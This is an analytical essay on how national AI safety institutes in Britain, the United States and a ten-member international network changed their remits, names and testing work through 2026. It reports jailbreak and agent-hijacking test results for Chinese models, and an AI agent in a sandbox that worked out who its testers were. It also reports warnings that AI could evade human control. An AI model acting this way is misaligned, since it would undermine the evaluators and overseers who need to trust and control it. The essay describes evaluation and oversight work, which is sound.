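The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members promised to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development, "in line with our mandates". The statement referred to the risks of advanced AI without naming any particular harm, so no member had to widen or narrow its remit to sign. The members also recognised the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity, which mattered more to some of them than to others.

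The network chose topics that suited this arrangement, including synthetic content, which can be used for fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The American institute had already written guidance on it, and South Korea and Australia offered research money. The US government announced its taskforce on AI and national security at the same time, but only American agencies belonged to it. Variengien and Martinet had warned in *AI Safety Institutes* that institutes find it harder to share information when their mandates focus on national security. The members therefore had practical reasons to begin with less secret subjects.

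The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which was a pilot. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, hallucination and ability in several languages. They learned that small differences in method could change the results. None of the three topics required the members to agree on which harms were most important.

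Singapore led the second test, which was much closer to its own interests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgements.

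Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though results stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In languages including Cantonese, Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues treat these findings as indicative, because they ran the tests only once in each language and few people checked the answers. They also found that literal translation was not enough, since a prompt may refer to people or customs that make no sense elsewhere.

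For the third test, on agents, the members divided the work. Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the everyday risks in Singapore's strand. A user asks an agent to post messages from a file, and one message contains a password. A safe agent leaves the password out or asks the user what to do. This division let the United Kingdom follow its security remit while other members studied more ordinary failures.

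The members did not have equal influence over these tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from checking answers in the second test to writing ten fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. A network can therefore include many languages and still leave most decisions about method to a few well-resourced institutes. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not named as a participant in the reports on the two later tests.

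In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate it. Ministers presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, rather than a turn to security, and said this would help build public trust and encourage adoption. Institutes with different remits can also share this purpose more easily, because they can agree on how to run a sound test while disagreeing about which harms to test for.

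The network has worked this way since. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which is meant for independent evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it covers how to define the aim of a test, compare results, draw out a model's full capabilities and keep records. Singapore's institute published an article around the same time on how to test a whole AI system as people use it, and France's published one on what to test first when money and time are short.

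### Which explanations fit

The lack of domestic frontier developers does not seem to fully explain why these institutes cover more harms. None of the five countries has a company that competes on equal terms with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their governments have good reason to study how people use imported models. But Britain is in a similar position. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, and the British institute became known for testing American models.

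Access to those models may matter more than where the developers are based. Without early access, an institute can still test released products for bias or poor performance in the local language, but it can contribute less to work on new dangers. South Korea fits this pattern. Its team was concentrating on dangerous capabilities in 2026, the year it or its ministry reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The timing is only suggestive, because the models had also become more dangerous by then. The lack of a leading developer can even be a reason to specialise in severe risks. ZDNet Korea's *Korea Aims to Become a 'Third-Party Evaluator'* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) describes South Korea's hope of assessing frontier systems if the United States and China cannot inspect each other's.

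Language explains some of the breadth, especially in Singapore. The second joint test gave institutes evidence that a model with good safeguards in English may be less safe in other languages. The test used part of *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a set of 1,800 questions and reference answers that Japanese researchers built to reflect Japanese society instead of translating an English collection. But testing in more languages does not necessarily mean covering more harms, since an institute concerned only with biological weapons would still want to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Telugu.

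Existing policy is a better explanation. Japan's institute drew its six elements of AI safety from the government's AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024. Of the ten principles in the guidelines, it took the seven that apply to everyone involved in AI, then left out accountability, which it thought would follow from the other six. Singapore's institute grew out of a centre for digital trust, and India's inherited projects on responsible AI.

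The United States shows that broad existing policy does not by itself produce an institute with a broad remit. NIST had a broad framework for managing AI risks before it had an AI safety institute, and Japan's institute used that framework as a source for its guide. But the US government left discrimination in lending and hiring to other agencies and assigned frontier models to its institute. A host agency with wide duties does not guarantee a broad remit either, since few agencies have wider duties than NIST. It matters more whether a government divides AI policy among several bodies or expects its institute to help with most of it.

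The main reason was probably a wish to promote the adoption of AI. Japan's institute wrote that its guide was not intended to limit the use of AI and that good evaluation would encourage innovation. Kim Myung-joo promised to remove obstacles for Korean companies expanding abroad, and 24 companies and other organisations joined his institute's consortium on its opening day. A hospital or bank deciding whether to buy an AI system is more likely to worry about false answers, leaked records and unfair treatment than about biological weapons, so an institute that wants to reassure such customers has to take everyday harms seriously. Britain, by contrast, had kept adoption out of its institute's job from the start.

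## What changed when Britain's institute moved from safety to security?

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

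The announcement also added a criminal misuse team to the institute. The team would study crime jointly with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

The new mandate was never limited to catastrophic risks, because it includes fraud and abuse images, which can ruin lives but are not catastrophic. People commit the named harms deliberately, whereas biased software usually harms people without anyone intending it.

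Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons select committee on science and technology, in a letter that the science department was dealing with the excluded subjects in other ways. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supported projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and its work on AI assurance was meant to ensure that organisations adopted AI safely. Neither programme, as Kyle described them, would test frontier models for bias before release.

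The letter addressed loss of control, which the press release had not mentioned. Kyle told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, from any country.

Kyle's written statement to Parliament the same day, headed "AI Security Institute", put the exclusion more softly, saying that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. It presented this as a description of the institute's current work, whereas the press release had announced a decision about its future work. Neither document mentioned privacy, psychological effects or trust in institutions, which the founding paper had also listed under societal impacts, so the institute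 had some room to continue working on them.

### Continuity or concession?

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Its testing record largely supports this, since none of its 2024 reports on leading models covered societal impacts.

But the founding paper had given societal impacts the same standing as weapons. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on wider harms, including the manipulation of public opinion and biased AI in transport and emergency services. Hogarth's account is therefore a fairer description of what the testers mostly did than of what the government had originally asked them to do.

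Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but promised a "renewed focus" in the same sentence. The main testing programme continued, and the crime team was an addition to it. Yet Kyle wrote in his letter that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", which implies that something had needed correcting.

Others saw the renaming as a concession to Washington, mainly because of its timing. President Trump had recently revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In the week of the renaming, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer concluded that Britain was falling into step with Trump. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* also connected the renaming with Britain's refusal to sign the declaration,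 which the government had said lacked "practical clarity".

The wording of the announcement gives this reading some support. Ministers ruled out freedom of speech as a subject for testing even though the founding paper had not listed it, which suggests they had in mind an audience that worried about it. Kyle's statement to Parliament also praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

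However, Meyer cited no American request for the change. The institute had also begun to narrow its testing in February 2024, when Biden was president and the Conservatives still governed Britain. A wish to please the Trump administration may help explain the new name and how ministers presented it, but not the shift itself, which was already under way.

The case that Britain made the change to please industry is weaker. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services, and Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". But the agreement came from a separate Sovereign AI unit, and the institute kept its tests for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, which are probably the most likely to embarrass a developer. Dropping bias did little to help companies, because the institute had not been publishing bias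 results for their leading models.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. The announcement only partly supports this, since the laboratory's stated role was to help assess the risks of frontier AI. The UK institute also had links with the security services before its name changed, as the director of GCHQ had sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that preceded it.

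Most likely, ministers made official the narrower focus that staff had already begun to adopt, and chose a moment when Washington would also welcome it. Making it official still mattered, because the institute could previously have returned to bias testing whenever it had the people and the time, but afterwards doing so would have meant contradicting a minister's public statement.

### What changed in the research

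The change is hard to measure precisely because there seems to be no public breakdown of the institute's staff or grants by subject. The technical team roughly tripled between May 2024 and 2026, so security work could have expanded greatly without taking anyone off societal impacts. The institute's stated priorities and publications are better evidence of the change.

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said the institute was committed to researching the most serious emerging risks. Her examples were cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems. She did not list societal impacts, though she did not present the list as complete.

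| | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias** | In the founding paper; experiments with career advice and image generators | Officially outside the institute's focus |
| **Crime** | Mainly cybercrime, as a form of misuse | A separate team working with the Home Office |
| **Loss of control** | One of four areas for testing | Still a priority, and much more prominent by late 2026 |
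| **How AI affects its users** | A survey on human-like chatbots; grants for research on societal resilience | Studies of persuasion, of whether AI discloses what it is, and of how people use agents |

The institute continued to work on loss of control, although Meyer thought on the day of the announcement that it no longer seemed to be focusing on the subject. In December 2025 it published a report on trends in frontier AI, which found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". A House of Lords Library briefing later quoted the report.

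For example, in an April 2026 experiment, staff at the AI Security Institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the team's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This matters because a system that can identify its testers may behave differently during the test.

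The institute also published a good deal on cyberattacks that spring. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly at multi-step simulated attacks, and it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use advanced models.

### What became of societal impacts

Part of the societal-impacts programme continued without that label. Several later projects, including the persuasion study in *Science* and the RealityTest benchmark, would fit the institute's definition of societal impacts, as revised in February 2024. In spring 2026 the institute also studied 177,000 tools that AI agents can use, to learn what people do with agents.

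Researchers could defend all of these projects on security grounds. A hostile government might use a persuasive chatbot for propaganda, and a fraudster might use one that pretends to be human. That argument is harder to make for the 2023 test of biased career advice, and the institute does not appear to have published a follow-up. The renaming therefore seems to have ended the institute's public work on discrimination, but not its social science.

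### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department that month. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. It directs the government's whole AI strategy, including growth and the reform of public services, whereas the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 existed mainly to do research.

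The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but it also put testing and adoption under the same department, after the government had separated them in 2023. An adverse test result could now be awkward for colleagues trying to introduce AI across the civil service, though there is no public evidence that anyone has pressured the testers.

The reorganisation also weakened Kyle's 2025 assurance, which had relied on the science department to handle bias. The culture department took over online safety and disinformation, and the ministry for housing and local government took over the government's equality office. The fact sheet listed no new home for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the assurance work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, regretted the loss of a department that it thought had sensibly combined related policies. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map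 of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered across government and reported that experts were divided about the changes. At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's website still described it as part of the old department.

The institute's leadership changed too. Henry de Zoete was director by September. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of that month for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new taskforce.

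### Seventeen days without early access

The institute relied on voluntary access to models, and in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest one. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the justification "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

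The Trump administration reversed its request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported. British access had been in doubt for 17 days. If ministers had hoped in 2025 that a security mandate would protect the institute's relations with Washington, the dispute showed that it did little. The institute now covered a narrower range of harms but was no less dependent on American companies and their government.

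### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October, the day after news of the reversal, the government announced several measures on AI risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models again. The other measures mostly concerned cyber defence and AI agents:

- The government would extend two pilot projects in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems.
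- The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster and further than other emergencies.
- Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect services such as hospitals from AI systems that escape human oversight.
- They would also look at how organisations could report near misses, so that others could learn from them before anyone came to harm.

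Much of this was a promise to examine a problem, and the government still had to settle the details with Parliament and the operators of essential services. But in the announcement, the government treated loss of control as something the state should prepare for, alongside ordinary cyberattacks. It also gave the institute a role in emergency planning, which is more practical than measuring what models can do.

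In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that the government's responsibility began with protecting people from "new social harms". The examples were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a ban on social media for children under 16. Narayan was working on such harms with another cabinet minister, Lisa Nandy. The speech later mentioned the institute as a source of expertise on advanced systems and technical standards. Societal harm was therefore still a priority for the government, but ministers handled it mainly through legislation and other departments.

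### Is the institute still fit for purpose?

When Taylor asked in late October whether the institute was still fit for purpose, the wider argument was mostly about its powers. A parliamentary committee had already written to the government about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, which UK Parliament published, the committee asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or new legal requirements were needed.

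In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged the institute highly effective. They credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting talented specialists to government despite lower pay. But they worried that it had no legal right to see the models its work depends on. They wanted it to rely less on early access and to help build a British industry of independent AI testers, which they acknowledged would require a wider mandate. They also warned against overstretching its technical staff. Although they proposed a broader institute, they did not propose that it return to work on bias.

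A parliamentary committee had a different complaint. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), objected that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Job losses were outside the priorities ministers had given the institute, yet Byrne called the meeting "central" to the inquiry. MPs evidently expected the government's main centre of AI expertise to help them with more than security.

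### The directors' letter

On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the speed of AI development. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

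Some coverage made the letter sound more definite than the passages Burnham read. The Straits Times quoted the institute as saying that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, Burnham says this in his own words, between the two quotations.

The letter shows how much the institute's emphasis had changed since Munich. Kyle's 2025 announcement was about criminals and hostile states, and the letter to MPs ten days later added loss of control. By the end of 2026, the directors' most prominent warning was about AI that people might fail to control even if nobody meant any harm.

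Burnham responded by creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and by proposing four principles for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The principles are that people should be able to control AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham suggested that some of these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. The Prime Minister's Office also announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and that other countries could draw on the institute's expertise.

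The institute has therefore taken on more kinds of work since 2025, though ministers have not made bias one of its priorities again. The government's latest Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much would go to the institute when it announced the money.

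## How did bias and misinformation become a partisan issue for the US institute?

Almost a year before Britain renamed its institute, people in the American AI industry were worrying that the word "safety" covered too much. In March 2024 a committee of executives, academics and others who advise the White House held a panel on what the term should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that one attendee feared a broad definition would tie content moderation, an inherently political subject, to the non-political work of preventing biological attacks, and that conservatives might then see all of it as "woke AI".

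Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wanted different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Albergotti agreed that these were separate jobs and pointed to the federal workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs, or cut carbon emissions.

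Albergotti cited the US institute as an example of the problem, describing its mandate as running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. That description fit President Biden's executive order better than it fit the institute, whose published tests never covered privacy or jobs. Outsiders could easily confuse the two, because the administration had announced both in the same week.

### What each side meant by bias

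Republicans argued that if the government judges whether an AI system's answers are biased or false, it will end up policing political opinion. They had already made this charge against the cybersecurity agency CISA over its work on election misinformation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". President Trump said the next month that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

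This argument has some force even when testing is voluntary, because a company that wants the government's goodwill may adjust its model to suit the testers. On many political questions, the testers have no neutral answer to compare the model's answer with. Some critics, including Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, also suspected a tactic. Solana told Albergotti that a "purposeful confusion of terms" benefited people preoccupied with diversity, who were good at working within bureaucracies.

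Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in the Biden White House, took the other side. She argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies and governments use unchecked technology to pursue power and profit "at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy", and that making advanced AI safe includes reducing those risks. She told Albergotti that the definition of AI safety had always been broad and that Britain had tried to narrow it. Her examples were young people's mental health, fraud against older people and algorithmic surveillance of workers, and she thought addressing each of them had some support in both parties.

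Discrimination is probably the strongest part of the Democratic case. Federal law already forbids lenders and employers to discriminate by race or sex, and testers can measure this bias by changing only the applicant's race or sex. The British institute used a similar method in its test of career advice. Under Biden, NIST's agreement with the US institute's research partners encouraged them to find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to B&T, a trade magazine. Wealth is a less obvious choice, since a bank may lawfully consider how much money an applicant has.

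The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Testing for misinformation often requires officials to decide which political claims are true, but they can test whether a model rejects women more often than men with the same finances without making that kind of judgment. "Bias" can refer to either problem, so a politician who objected to officials judging political speech could easily end up also opposing tests for unlawful discrimination.

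### From repeal to a new name

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because it was a unit of the Commerce Department and its existence did not depend on the order. A month later, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in a mass dismissal of probationary employees, who are recent hires and easier to remove. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was new.

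The dismissals affected agencies across the government, so they are weak evidence of hostility to the institute's work in particular. Vice President Vance's remarks in Paris that month are somewhat stronger evidence. He said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", at a summit to which the institute's staff were not invited. Lutnick's position was less clear. Fortune (2025) noted that he had praised NIST's scientists, and its AI work in particular, at his confirmation hearing three weeks before the dismissals.

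In March, NIST sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a *WIRED* report republished by EMEA Tribune, NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It still wanted them to study bias, but of a different kind, and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

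NIST also removed references to tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material. This was a larger change for the institute than the loss of "fairness", since it had never published a test of fairness but had worked on synthetic content from the start. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had emphasised watermarking in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. By April 2025 the directive on ideological bias was reaching government scientists too. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) described the tension this created at NIST, which had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

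On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would remain at NIST and continue to make voluntary testing agreements with developers. Its national security evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

Bias qualifies as "demonstrable," since researchers have demonstrated it many times. Loss of control fits the word less well, because much of the concern is about systems that do not exist yet. Bias in lending falls outside these evaluations because it is not a matter of national security. Unlike the British government in February, Lutnick did not explicitly exclude it, but none of the duties he listed would naturally include it.

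Some of the institute's other duties were openly political. It was to assess "malign foreign influence" arising from rival countries' AI systems, compare American and foreign capabilities, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a turn from public accountability and the reduction of long-term risks towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. That description fits the new name and the international duties well, but the institute's testing changed less. The taskforce on AI and national security, founded under Biden, continued to grow and included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

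### The AI Action Plan and the order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which affected NIST's older and broader work on AI. NIST's risk management framework is a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use. Brookings reported that the administration told NIST to revise it "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST did not have to abandon the framework, and its AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017, since renamed), still listed it in September 2026.

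The order against "woke AI", which Trump signed on 23 July, bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. According to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, the order defines this bias as diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", and calls these an "existential threat to reliable AI". Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

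Fairness was therefore an official goal again four months after NIST removed the word from its research agreement. Someone in government would also have to judge whether a chatbot's answers were impartial, the kind of judgement Republicans had objected to. Brookings said the policy sounded like "top-down censorship from the president" and a violation of the First Amendment.

A defender of the order could reply that any customer may choose what to buy, and that it does not stop companies from selling other models to the public. This distinction is reasonable, but it may not matter much in practice, because federal contracts are valuable and a developer may prefer changing its main model to maintaining a separate one for the government.

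The Action Plan also gave the institute itself the new task of studying leading Chinese models and publishing the results. Officials were already examining these models' politics. About two weeks earlier, Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) had described a government memo on joint work by the State and Commerce Departments. Staff asked Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, then scored how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions.

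### How the institute tested DeepSeek

The institute published its first major evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

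The security results were more serious. In one test, agents in a simulated workplace came across malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In another test, which used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A government of either party would want to know about such weaknesses before officials or companies adopted the models.

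The institute also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Staff then checked how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. Such a test might ask what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and check whether the answer denies the killings.

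NIST's summary emphasised that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American ones did, but the underlying rates were low, even on questions chosen for their political sensitivity. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated misleading narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

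The testers ran the models on their own computers instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so any slant they found was in the models themselves and not in a filter on the company's website. The tests do not show how the slant got there. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media enters AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Researchers also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Part of what the institute called censorship may therefore come from the Chinese-language internet and not from deliberate choices by DeepSeek, although the institute still found a clear difference between DeepSeek's models and the American ones.

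Testing for a foreign government's propaganda is easier to defend than judging what citizens say to one another, and buyers may reasonably want to know whether a model repeats such propaganda. But the method requires officials to decide which political claims are misleading, just as a test for domestic misinformation would. It also detects bias in only one direction, so a model that repeated the American government's positions without question could have done very well.

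The institute called its results preliminary and said that including a model was not an endorsement, as MeriTalk noted. Lutnick went much further, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported the political findings alongside those on cost and security, so readers could easily take them as results of the same kind.

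### What happened to the political measure

That autumn, the institute also gave the political test to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This time it reported a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the Party's talking points that a model agrees with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the model scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower scores in Spanish and Arabic. The institute had added questions to the test, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in its September report. On the new questions, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

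Its main reports on Chinese models in 2026 do not include the measure, and there seems to be no public explanation for the change.

| Published | Model | Political narratives | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2025** | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Measured in two languages | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| **December 2025** | Kimi K2 Thinking | Measured in four languages | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
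| **May 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| **July 2026** | GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |

The 2026 reports also suggest that staff were willing to publish results unfavorable to American companies. DeepSeek had looked expensive in the 2025 evaluation, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found the new model cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The institute had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the result. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against this Chinese model, though its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

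### The fight for control in 2026

The institute's worst political trouble came after it had narrowed its work, and it began with the choice of a director. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher and then reversed the decision, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the institute's acting director, according to ABC News.

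The institute's relations with industry were better. In May it announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the institute had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

At the end of that month, NIST relaunched the consortium of outside organisations that had supported the institute since 2024, and removed "safety" from its name. According to FedScoop, it had been unclear what the consortium was doing. The National (2026) quoted NIST as saying the consortium would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption". NIST also restarted its group on chemical and biological security, so the consortium's work would not be limited to adoption.

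The institute's reports then became a subject of dispute. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of leading models, a story summarised in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said the halt would last while the administration put the executive order into effect, and described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

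The first prominent objection came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd, who wrote on 26 June to the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) raised the reported halt and pointed out that the order gave duties to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA. His office described the letter as a request to let the institute resume publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The halt was only partial. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, but the public still could not see what the institute had found in the latest American models.

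In August the Commerce Department deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, linked the change to a dispute over another part of the department. There is no public evidence that the change has affected an AI evaluation. But NIST belongs to the same department, so its scientists may now find it harder to object if an official asks them to change a finding.

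The White House was also secretive about the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it completed that month. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents anyway.

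The institute received its third name that autumn, when Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The renaming changed very little. NIST's current list of the institute's duties is almost identical to Lutnick's of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes the phrase "demonstrable risks".

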